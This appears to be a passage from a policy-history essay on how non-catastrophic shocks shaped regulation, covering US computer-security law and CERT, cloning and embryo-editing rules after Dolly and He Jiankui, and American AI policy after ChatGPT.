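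The NSA wanted the job. An aide to its director later wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memo and quotes it in its *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

The dates fit Kaplan's account, but the government would probably have had to revise the 1977 policy anyway, because telephone networks and computers were merging. The film may well have sped up the work and made it easier to include computers. The decision to put the NSA at the centre seems to have come from the NSA itself, acting as a policy entrepreneur.

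### The 414s and the first computer-crime laws

That summer federal authorities were also investigating the 414s, a group of young people named after Milwaukee's telephone area code. They had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and one at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Time's *Computers* credited the break-ins and the film with focusing attention on computer security.

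The break-ins did very little damage. The Los Alamos machine held only unclassified data, and nothing of consequence happened at Sloan-Kettering, according to *Invasion of computers proved child's play*, a newspaper article from that October. But the group had reached the radiation treatment records of 6,000 cancer patients and could have altered their doses. The Senate Judiciary Committee still cited this danger three years later in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986).

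Congress was already interested in computer crime. A House subcommittee had held a hearing on a federal bill in September 1982, as the record in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) shows. In 1983 House members introduced six bills on the subject, and committees spent several days on the 414s and similar cases, according to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos. By the following April the Justice Department was hurrying to finish its own bill. Roberts (1984), in *Computer Crime Legislation*, explained why in a White House memo: Congressman William Hughes would go ahead with his bill on 26 April unless the administration submitted one first. (The memo's author, John Roberts, is now the chief justice.)

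Congress passed the first federal computer-crime law in October 1984. The law made it a felony to access classified information on a computer without authorisation, and a misdemeanour to break into a government computer or into financial records held by a bank.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended this law to computer fraud, trade in stolen passwords and damage to data. It applied to "federal interest" computers, meaning those used by the government or a financial institution, or those in a case that involved computers in more than one state. Damage normally had to cost the victims at least $1,000 in a year, but there was no minimum if it could affect someone's medical care, an exception that reflects the 414s case more clearly than any other part of the statute.

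The Senate committee rejected a broader law because it wanted to leave most cases to the states. It also declined to make officials guilty of federal trespass if they looked at files in their own department without permission, because it thought discipline at work was enough and wanted to protect whistleblowers.

The shock may have given legislators a misleading picture of the problem. After three days of hearings in 1983, Dan Glickman's House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials concluded in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the press concentrated on hackers, while the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. Estimates of the losses were also unreliable. In an American Bar Association survey that the Senate committee cited, more than a quarter of respondents reported losses, totalling between $145 million and $730 million in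 one year. But only 283 of about 1,000 organisations had replied, and victims may have been more willing to answer.

### Congress takes back civilian computers

NSDD-145 made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers. The director could examine government systems for weaknesses and review security standards. Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, chaired a new interagency committee in which defence and intelligence bodies had 12 of the 22 votes. The directive covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

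The new power in the directive Reagan signed, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), was mainly over civilian federal agencies. Kaplan describes the directive as putting the NSA in charge of every computer in the country, including personal ones, but it allowed the government only to encourage, advise and assist private owners. The NSA could examine another agency's facilities only with that agency's approval. Under the 1983 draft, the Commerce Department needed the approval of the NSA's director to issue computer standards, but the signed version left that approval to a group made up mostly of cabinet members.

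In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable. Only five had all three basic kinds of safeguard: physical, technical and administrative. Glickman's subcommittee had itself suggested in April 1984 that the Pentagon's computer security centre might take on a larger role, although it also mentioned creating a civilian equivalent.

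But many people in Congress distrusted how the administration had made this choice. As Glickman pointed out, a rule labeled a national security directive can escape public notice and congressional oversight. The inspector general of the health department, who led a study of computer crime in government, testified that he had not even seen the directive. A Treasury official replied that the drafters had invited every agency to their meetings. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything."

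In October 1986 Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, confirmed many of these fears by issuing a policy that extended the category of "sensitive" information to economic, agricultural, industrial and many other kinds of data. An official at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, said it covered any data worth spending money on. The president of the company behind Nexis, a commercial news database, feared the policy would cripple his industry. Civil liberties groups and engineers objected too. In March 1987 Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy after negotiating with the congressional committees.

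Glickman's bill to put a civilian agency in charge began in 1985 as a plan for training federal staff, based partly on his 1983 hearings. The alarm of summer 1983 therefore contributed to both the directive and the law that reversed part of it. The first version of the bill failed in 1986 under a procedure that required a two-thirds vote. Glickman tried again in January 1987, and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records the main argument against the bill. Latham and the NSA's director said the Bureau of Standards would duplicate work the NSA already did well. The Bureau's deputy director agreed that the NSA had skills his agency would probably never acquire, but still supported the bill.

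Reagan signed the Computer Security Act of 1987 on 8 January 1988. It made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards for sensitive but unclassified federal computer systems. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but it could decide which ones suited civilian agencies. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) reported that the act took these decisions away from the military. Agencies had to identify their sensitive systems, write a security plan for each and train their staff. The act gave nobody authority over privately owned information.

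The NSA kept trying to influence civilian security. In 1989 it signed a memorandum with the Bureau, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). EPIC regards the memorandum as an attempt by the NSA to recover the power it had lost. In July 1990 a presidential directive limited the NSA's formal responsibility to "national security systems", which hold classified information or serve military and intelligence purposes. NIST (1991) told federal agencies that they should call NIST about ordinary systems and the NSA about national security systems.

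### The worm of November 1988

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It spread between computers on its own by using flaws in common software, guessing weak passwords and exploiting the trust between machines that shared users. It kept copying itself until many computers slowed down or stopped. By the next morning it had reached most of the country's major research centres. University programmers worked out how it spread and posted fixes, and most sites had removed it within two days.

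The worm did not delete or change any files. Nobody knows how many computers it infected. The usual figure is 6,000. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), this figure reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected and applying it to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. In 2003 Carnegie Mellon was still writing that the worm had halted 10% of internet systems.

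The same Harvard researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories put their losses, mostly staff time, at $72,500 and $100,000, so the total cost must have been above the low end of that range.

The Morris worm was an early test of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO doubted that the law clearly applied, because Congress had not defined "access" and a program that only slowed a computer might not count as preventing its use. A jury still convicted Morris under the act in January 1990.

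### How CERT began

William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, whose ARPANET had grown into the internet, spent 72 hours answering calls about the worm. Scherlis then wrote to the agency's head to propose a "National Computer Infection Action Team".

On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to put the team there. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 6 December, less than five weeks after the worm. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), CERT received its first emergency call that night from a federal laboratory where someone was breaking into the computers.

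Nobody seems to have had a finished proposal ready before the worm, but CERT was easy to create. DARPA needed no new law and already sponsored the institute, and the coordination centre began with five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call. The worm had also made clear what was missing, since people who found it did not know whom to tell and Los Alamos received conflicting advice about repairs.

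The experts who had stopped the worm also wanted a coordination centre. More than 75 researchers and administrators met at the NSA's computer security centre on 8 November and made a coordination centre their first recommendation. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) endorsed the idea and proposed a round-the-clock national centre modelled on DARPA's team.

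DARPA (1988) also called CERT a prototype and said no single organisation could know every kind of computer well enough to respond alone. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre in February 1989. In 1990 response teams created an international forum, now called FIRST, to share information. Its early members included the US Air Force's team and one from the British government, and NIST ran its secretariat.

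### Does the worm belong here?

*WarGames* was fiction and hurt no one, but the worm cost money and interrupted work, so it might seem to be a small disaster rather than a non-catastrophic shock. It also resembles a near miss. The Pentagon's reviewers thought the department had avoided a "major catastrophe" thanks to a few talented people and the worm's particular design. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

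The worm still fits the definition, because it caused no mass harm and officials reacted mainly to what a worse program might do. But it is weaker evidence than the film that a shock can lead to new institutions without doing any damage. The disruption showed engineers specific failures to fix, which probably helps explain why they built something so quickly. The film and the 414s only showed that outsiders might get in, and officials spent the next four years disagreeing about who should keep them out.

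### Five measures with different powers

A fear of intruders and hostile programs ran through all these measures, but their powers had little in common.

| Measure | Time since the film or worm | Who had to comply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-145 (1984) | 15 months | Federal agencies | Could only advise private owners |
| First computer-crime law (1984) | 16 months | Everyone | Covered only government computers and certain records |
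| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | 3 years 4 months | Everyone | Left most cases to the states |
| Computer Security Act (signed 1988) | 4 years 7 months | Civilian federal agencies | No authority over private data |
| CERT (1988) | 5 weeks | Nobody | Could only make recommendations |

CERT was set up the fastest and had the least power, as in the invented example of the advisory office and the regulator. NSDD-145 fits that example less well. It gave the NSA considerable power without a vote in Congress, so public attention mattered less while officials were drafting it. But the NSA also did not have to win over its opponents, who later organised against the directive and got a law passed.

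CERT's lack of authority may have helped it win the trust of the people who understood the worm. Most of them worked at universities, and the meeting on 8 November concluded that the government would need their trust. But GAO thought voluntary teams were not enough, and recommended an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet.

None of the five measures required a software company to fix a dangerous flaw. More than a month after the worm, several companies had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the flaws it used. One large vendor told GAO that sending a fix to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. The crime laws could punish intruders but put no pressure on companies that left flaws unfixed.

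### What remains in 2026

By 1996 CERT had responded to more than 7,600 security incidents, according to the Software Engineering Institute. CERT became a partner of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. In 2015 Claims Journal counted 316 response teams in 69 countries, and CERT's first director was still in charge.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is still the main federal law against breaking into computers, and Congress has extended it far beyond the "federal interest" computers it covered in 1986. Later laws replaced the Computer Security Act, but NIST still writes security standards for civilian agencies.

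The committee that NSDD-145 created survives through its successors. It took over the work of a communications security committee dating from 1977, so the line of bodies is older than *WarGames*. Hansche records that the 1990 directive replaced it with the National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, which later became the Committee on National Security Systems. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave this committee 30 days to act on the defence of national security systems. It also told the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the computer-crime statute against people who use AI to break into computers.

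## Dolly the sheep, the gene-edited babies and the rules that followed

After the Morris worm, officials wanted to protect computers, but two later shocks in biology led people to call for bans. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, and politicians were soon discussing how to stop anyone from cloning a person. Hardly anyone in Congress defended human cloning, but the United States has never passed a federal law against it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. China made such experiments a specific crime about two years later.

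### Washington's response to Dolly

Ian Wilmut's group at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, replaced it with the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell, and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Biologists had experimented with similar transfers for over 40 years (National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1997), but using nuclei from embryos and fetuses.

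News of Dolly broke on 23 February 1997. The next day President Clinton (1997) asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of 18 advisers, to review the legal and ethical issues of cloning within ninety days. In early March he barred federal agencies from paying for the cloning of human beings. The commission reported on 9 June, 105 days after his request, and Clinton sent Congress a draft bill the same day.

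This was quick partly because the commission already existed. According to the Clinton White House, it was created in October 1995 and was working on two other issues when the news of Dolly arrived. A Baptist Press article that June wrongly reported that Clinton had set it up because of Dolly. The funding ban changed less than it seemed to, because the government already severely restricted federal money for research on human embryos. The ban did not apply to private clinics, and the commission could only advise.

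The commission concluded that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable for the time being, because the technique was too dangerous for the fetus and the child. It left open whether cloning would still be wrong if it became safe. It therefore recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to reconsider the question. It set aside the cloning of embryos for research, which it thought raised no new ethical issues.

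### How the dispute over research blocked a law

Congress could not avoid the question of research so easily. Scientists hoped to take stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of tissue, from cloned embryos. If the embryo was cloned from a patient's cell, the patient's immune system would probably not reject the tissue. But extracting the cells destroys the embryo, and many religious conservatives regarded that as killing.

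According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), a Chicago scientist, Richard Seed, announced in January 1998 that he intended to clone a human being, and members of Congress proposed both permanent and temporary bans. Medical organisations, the biotechnology industry and many scientists opposed these early bills, and none passed.

Congress came closest to banning human cloning in 2001. *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet* reports that the House voted 265 to 162 to ban the cloning of human embryos for any purpose, and rejected, by 249 to 178, a version that would have allowed it for research. The biotechnology industry had lobbied for that version, according to Coghill, while President Bush strongly opposed it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Federal Policies on Cloning* records that the Senate never voted on the House bill.

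In June 2002 Senator Sam Brownback tried to attach a cloning measure to a bill on terrorism insurance. The Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate on the insurance bill, which kept out unrelated amendments (Russo, *Cloning ban delayed*). The House passed another ban in February 2003, according to NIH, the federal medical research agency, but it did not become law either. In the 2005–2006 Congress, even the House passed nothing on cloning.

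Expert advisers also agreed about cloning to produce children but not about cloning for research. In 2002 Bush's bioethics council unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children, but voted only 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, supported the same ban but wanted to permit cloning for research.

A legislature can fail to ban something that all its members oppose. Suppose all 100 members of a senate oppose cloning babies, but 45 will vote only for a ban that also covers cloning for research, 45 only for a ban that exempts research, and 10 for either. Each bill gets 55 votes, so both fail if ending debate takes 60.

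Neither side had much reason to accept the other's bill. Supporters of the full ban argued that research cloning would inevitably lead to a cloned baby. A narrower law would also have allowed scientists to create cloned embryos but forbidden anyone to let them develop. Once cloned babies were illegal, opponents of research cloning would have lost their most popular argument. Supporters of research cloning feared that the House bill would stop Americans from receiving treatments developed abroad, because it banned importing anything derived from a cloned embryo.

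Further shocks did not end the deadlock. An American company announced cloned human embryos in November 2001, though none developed far enough to yield stem cells. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, announced a cloned baby but never produced evidence. South Korean scientists reported stem cells from cloned embryos in 2004 and 2005, but their university later found that they had fabricated the results. Each announcement renewed attention but also gave both sides a new example. More attention can rescue a proposal that lacks public interest, but it can't rescue one whose supporters disagree about its contents.

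A law also became less urgent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered human cloning illegal under its existing powers. In 2001 it investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia, which closed shortly afterwards. Nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists.

### Bans outside Congress

States could choose either version of the ban without waiting for a national compromise. In 1997, California imposed a five-year ban on cloning people, which it later made permanent, but it allowed cloning for research. Michigan banned both in 1998.

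In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more member countries than the European Union, opened a protocol for signature. Countries that ratify it must ban the creation of a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol lets each country define "human being", so governments that disagreed about embryos could still sign. It added to a convention on biomedicine that the Council had adopted in 1996, before the public had heard of Dolly.

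Britain had regulated work on human embryos through a licensing authority since the early 1990s, and ministers thought this covered cloning. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that it did not, because a cloned embryo does not come from fertilisation. Dolly had made people worry about cloning, but it was this ruling that prompted Parliament to act when it did. Less than three weeks later, it passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. An appeal court soon reversed the ruling. The short act left research to the licensing system, and in 2004 the authority allowed a team at Newcastle to begin cloning embryos for research.

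The United Nations had the same dispute as Congress. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning people in 2001, and the United States and others insisted that it also cover cloning for research. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

| Measure | Cloned babies | Cloned embryos for research |
|---|---|---|
| US funding ban (1997) | No federal money | Federal money already restricted |
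| California (1997) | Banned | Allowed |
| Michigan (1998) | Banned | Banned |
| Council of Europe protocol (1998) | Banned in countries that ratify | Left to each country |
| Britain (2001) | Banned | Allowed with a licence |
| UN declaration (2005) | Non-binding call for a ban | Included if incompatible with human dignity |

### What He Jiankui did

The second shock came from an experiment that broke an existing prohibition. He Jiankui's team used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV normally needs to enter cells. The fathers in the experiment had HIV, but doctors could already prevent them from infecting their children. Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022), in *Human Genome Editing After the “CRISPR Babies”*, report that scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment as unjustified and even reckless.

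CRISPR can cut an embryo's DNA in the wrong place, or the cell can repair the cut badly. Different cells in one embryo may also end up with different edits, a condition called mosaicism. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that testing cannot rule this out because a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells before the pregnancy begins. For example, if a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a bad edit and the laboratory tests five at random, it will miss the bad edit 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A child could also pass a mistake on to later generations.

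The scientist had also deceived people. *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, an essay on the forum of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, lists a falsified ethics approval, falsified safety data and improper inducements to the participants.

### The rules China already had

China had banned this kind of experiment years earlier. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) identifies two sets of rules. Technical standards under a 2001 regulation on fertility treatment prohibited genetically manipulating human embryos for reproduction. Ethics guidelines from 2003 allowed scientists to edit embryos for research and grow them for up to 14 days, but not to implant them.

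The weakness of these rules was their penalties. The 2003 guidelines had none, and the 2001 regulation set a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, about $4,300. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, because he had no medical licence. A licensed doctor who did the same thing might have escaped prison. Chinese bioethicists writing for The Hastings Center called it "ridiculous" to reduce the affair to illegal medical practice.

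The shock therefore gave China stronger penalties for something it had already forbidden. The main changes were:

- **Civil code (2020).** Research on human genes and embryos must follow the law and must not endanger health or violate moral principles. China had been revising the code since 2002, and Technology Networks' *China Set to Tighten Regulations on the Application of Gene Editing* calls the clause a last-minute addition prompted by the scandal. Legislators added it in April 2019, five months after the announcement.
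- **Biosecurity law (2020).** Researchers who carry out prohibited work face large fines and bans of ten years to life. Wang and colleagues attribute the proposal to the gene-edited babies and its speed partly to COVID-19.
- **Criminal law (December 2020).** Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo became a crime, with up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven in especially serious ones.

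The Hastings Center essay suggests that the new crime still covers only people without medical qualifications. But Wang and colleagues read it as applying to licensed doctors too, and the text they quote begins with "whoever". Judges still have to decide what makes a case "serious".

China also created a national science ethics committee and tightened ethical review of research. In 2023 the government revoked the committee's administrative function, and it now classes the committee as a group of academic experts (Zhang 2024, *China's ethics guidelines*). The committee's medical subcommittee wrote guidelines in 2024 that repeated the ban on editing embryos for reproduction. Zhang counted this as at least the fourth national version of the ban in recent years, and took the guidelines as a sign that the government was about to give more support to other gene-editing research.

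The detailed rules for hospitals took much longer. Genetic Literacy Project's *China tightens gene-editing regulations in wake of CRISPR baby scandal* (2019) describes draft rules that the health ministry issued three months after the announcement. The final version, the Chinese State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), took effect on 1 May 2026, more than seven years after the draft. A hospital that conducts prohibited research can now be fined 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if it made large profits. These fines are at least 33 times the old maximum. Inspectors can also enter hospitals, copy records and seize equipment.

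This regulation treats embryo experiments as clinical research if doctors then implant the embryos. It bars clinical research that other rules prohibit or that raises major ethical problems, but does not itself explicitly forbid embryo editing. If China relaxed those other rules, a procedure for reviewing such experiments would already exist.

### Why China acted faster than the United States

China's legislature rarely rejects what the leadership wants, and no opposition party or organised lobby could hold up a bill the way both sides did in the US Senate. The government also had to answer for a scandal at home, whereas no American had cloned a human. The civil code was already before the legislature, so the drafters only had to add one clause.

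But politics is only part of the explanation. China had separated research from reproduction in 2003, as Britain had done through its licensing system. The new crime covers implanting an edited embryo but not laboratory work, so legislators did not have to settle the moral status of embryos. Britain also acted within weeks in 2001, despite having an elected parliament and an active opposition, which suggests that having a narrow question to settle matters at least as much as having an authoritarian government.

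The United States already had a barrier to embryo editing before He Jiankui's announcement. Since late 2015 Congress has attached a rider of about 100 words to its annual spending laws that stops the FDA from considering any proposed trial with gene-edited embryos. Because such a trial needs the FDA's permission, nobody can legally begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress had been unable to pass a cloning law, but it could pass this rider, partly because it was a small part of a spending bill that members needed to pass anyway. The rider also left privately funded laboratory research alone. It lapses unless Congress renews it, and in 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it. The full committee soon restored it, and the scandal over He's announcement probably helped.

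### The moratorium proposal and the World Health Organization

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on editing embryos, eggs or sperm to make children. They suggested that no country allow it for an initial period of perhaps five years, though laboratory research could continue. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad agreement among its own people.

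David Baltimore, the biologist who had chaired the conference where He Jiankui presented the experiment, objected that fixed rules did not suit such a fast-moving science. A voluntary pause would also have been hard to enforce, and it probably would not have stopped He Jiankui, who had already ignored his own country's rules. But he had also supported his plans by citing a 2017 report from the US National Academies, which allowed for embryo editing under strict conditions. A clear statement that it was too early to edit embryos would at least have removed that excuse.

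The World Health Organization (WHO) had set up an expert committee soon after the scandal. In 2019 the committee said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed, but it did not endorse the proposed moratorium. It supported a public registry of gene-editing trials, and in 2021 it published a framework to help governments regulate the technology. In the framework, which WHO cannot force governments to adopt, the committee warned that clinics might move to countries with little oversight.

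Wang and colleagues reported that by late 2022 the registry held only 130 trials, and nobody had yet set up the international system for reporting suspicious experiments that scientists had been requesting since 2018. Regulation still came mainly from national laws. They cite a survey of 106 countries, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. The others had no clear ban or no information on the subject.

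### Companies and embryo editing in 2025 and 2026

NPR (2025) reported in August 2025 that Cathy Tie's company, then called Manhattan Project, was the first to announce publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies. The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie then started Origin Genomics, a New York company that was testing its technology on cells that September.

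Origin Genomics said at its launch that it would operate only in the United States and follow federal and state regulations. But Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which help patients get unapproved treatments, as a way around federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). The center opposes editing embryos to make children.

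Other companies have looked abroad. Undark reports that Preventive, which says it wants to correct serious genetic diseases, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A founder of Bootstrap Bio, which promotes genes for intelligence, has talked about testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone of Honduras. Private contracts may also limit these companies, because the Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, prohibits its licensees from using them to modify inherited genes.

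The medical market for embryo editing is small. Parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and Undark cites an estimate of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Numbers are higher elsewhere, and in sub-Saharan Africa perhaps thousands of couples risk passing on sickle cell disease. But a company that needs many paying customers has a reason to also offer enhancements. Max Berry, a co-founder of another start-up, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that there was no real benefit in using the technique against disease, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies.

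Laboratory work has also moved forward. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) describes a Columbia University experiment with base editing, which changes DNA without cutting through both strands. The team edited two places in the DNA of single-cell human embryos and did not implant them. Alexis Komor, a scientist who helped develop gene editing, said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers. An embryo-screening company supported the work.

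In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on making children from edited embryos. They estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Berry thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within one or two years.

In April 2026 the American rider was still in force. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might loosen the restrictions, given its support for fertility treatment and dislike of regulation, and Manhattan Genomics had campaigned to revise the rider. Any permanent law would have to address the difference between preventing disease and enhancing children, which could divide legislators much as research cloning did. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities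 in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

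## ChatGPT and American AI policy, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI, and his administration had announced an institute to test advanced models. In 2025 President Trump revoked the order, and his commerce secretary renamed the institute. Congress has not passed a general law on AI, just as it never banned human cloning. But states have begun to write binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

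### What existed before ChatGPT

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Most of it promoted research, for example through a White House coordinating office and new university institutes. But Congress also gave NIST, which had set security standards for civilian government computers since 1988, two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

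NIST published drafts in March and August 2022 and the final framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. NIST was meeting a deadline from the 2020 law, not responding to ChatGPT. The White House had also issued a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022.

Ethical risks had rarely given federal officials a reason to act. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) used Kingdon's scheme to analyse 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Many called for attention to ethics in general terms, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical. The documents contained more concrete proposals on privacy than on inequality, perhaps because officials thought privacy had a technical fix. Schiff, who finished revising the article a month before ChatGPT's release, thought people who could turn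 ethical worries into specific proposals might still find a willing audience.

Some states had started to legislate too. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. States under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws. Democrats favored consumer protection more than Republicans did, while both parties backed bills to attract investment. Parinandi's examples of consumer protection concern specific uses of algorithms, such as screening job applicants or deciding on home loans, rather than general-purpose models.

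### From the Senate hearing to the safety institute

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive | None |
| 21 July 2023 | Safety commitments by seven companies | Voluntary |
| September to December 2023 | Nine Senate forums on AI | None |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Binding on federal agencies, with a reporting duty for some developers |
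| 1 November 2023 | Announcement of the AI Safety Institute | No power over companies |

At the May hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. The subcommittee's two leaders, a Democrat and a Republican, published an outline for such a system that September, but it never became law.

In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September.

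Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, then held nine closed forums where senators listened to executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. They left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

Biden's executive order had more force, though most of it was instructions to federal agencies about their own work. Its main demand on companies used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents require information from industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and report the results of their safety tests. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had taken about a fifth of that. The rule did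 not let the government stop a company from releasing a model.

The Commerce Department put the AI Safety Institute inside NIST and assigned it to develop tests and guidelines. By April 2024 the institute had a leadership team of seven, headed by Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House adviser. Congress had provided $10 million for it that March. By comparison, ARPA's first appropriation in 1958 was $520 million, not adjusted for inflation.

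Like CERT after the Morris worm, the institute depended on cooperation, because it could not require a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company.

### Why Congress passed no general law

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. They name the lack of consensus in Congress as the biggest obstacle to a comprehensive law.

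Members of Congress did not agree on which problem a general AI law should solve, whereas in the cloning debate they had at least agreed on what they most wanted to stop. Some worried about faked images, others about jobs, copyright, discrimination or weapons, and many thought the greatest danger was falling behind China. Any bill also needed support from both parties, because Republicans controlled the House from January 2023 while Democrats held the Senate and the White House.

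The timing was also bad. Lister Hill and Carl Elliott had worked on education bills for years by 1957, but senators in 2023 began by asking experts what to do. Schumer's group published its plan eighteen months after ChatGPT's release and six months before an election. A general AI law was much like the twenty-month proposal in the invented example, because none of the work had been done in advance.

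Congress could still pass a narrow bill. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law addressed a harm with identifiable victims and a simple remedy.

In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, but Congress never passed it. A new administration could therefore change the institute's name and purpose without Congress's approval.

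### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence that ChatGPT changed officials' minds comes from local government. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and asked 504 the same questions in spring 2023.

| Officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
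| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall rise. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about six points. The rise also remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other characteristics. Republican support seems to have grown more, but the difference between the parties' changes was not statistically significant.

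Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. The share who expected the effects to be negative overall rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected them to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

More officials wanted the government to act, but the researchers found no significant change in support for any specific policy, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots. Congress was in roughly the same position. The survey might have missed smaller changes, though, because each person answered only five of the fifteen questions about specific policies.

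Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each year, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. Perhaps officials worried about AI became more willing to answer a survey about it. A change in the party mix does not explain the result, since the Republican share of the sample rose from 55% to 59%, which should have lowered support for regulation.

GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and several image generators also came out between the two surveys, so the results capture the combined effect of ChatGPT, these other releases and the publicity around them. Biden's order cannot have contributed, because he signed it months after the second survey.

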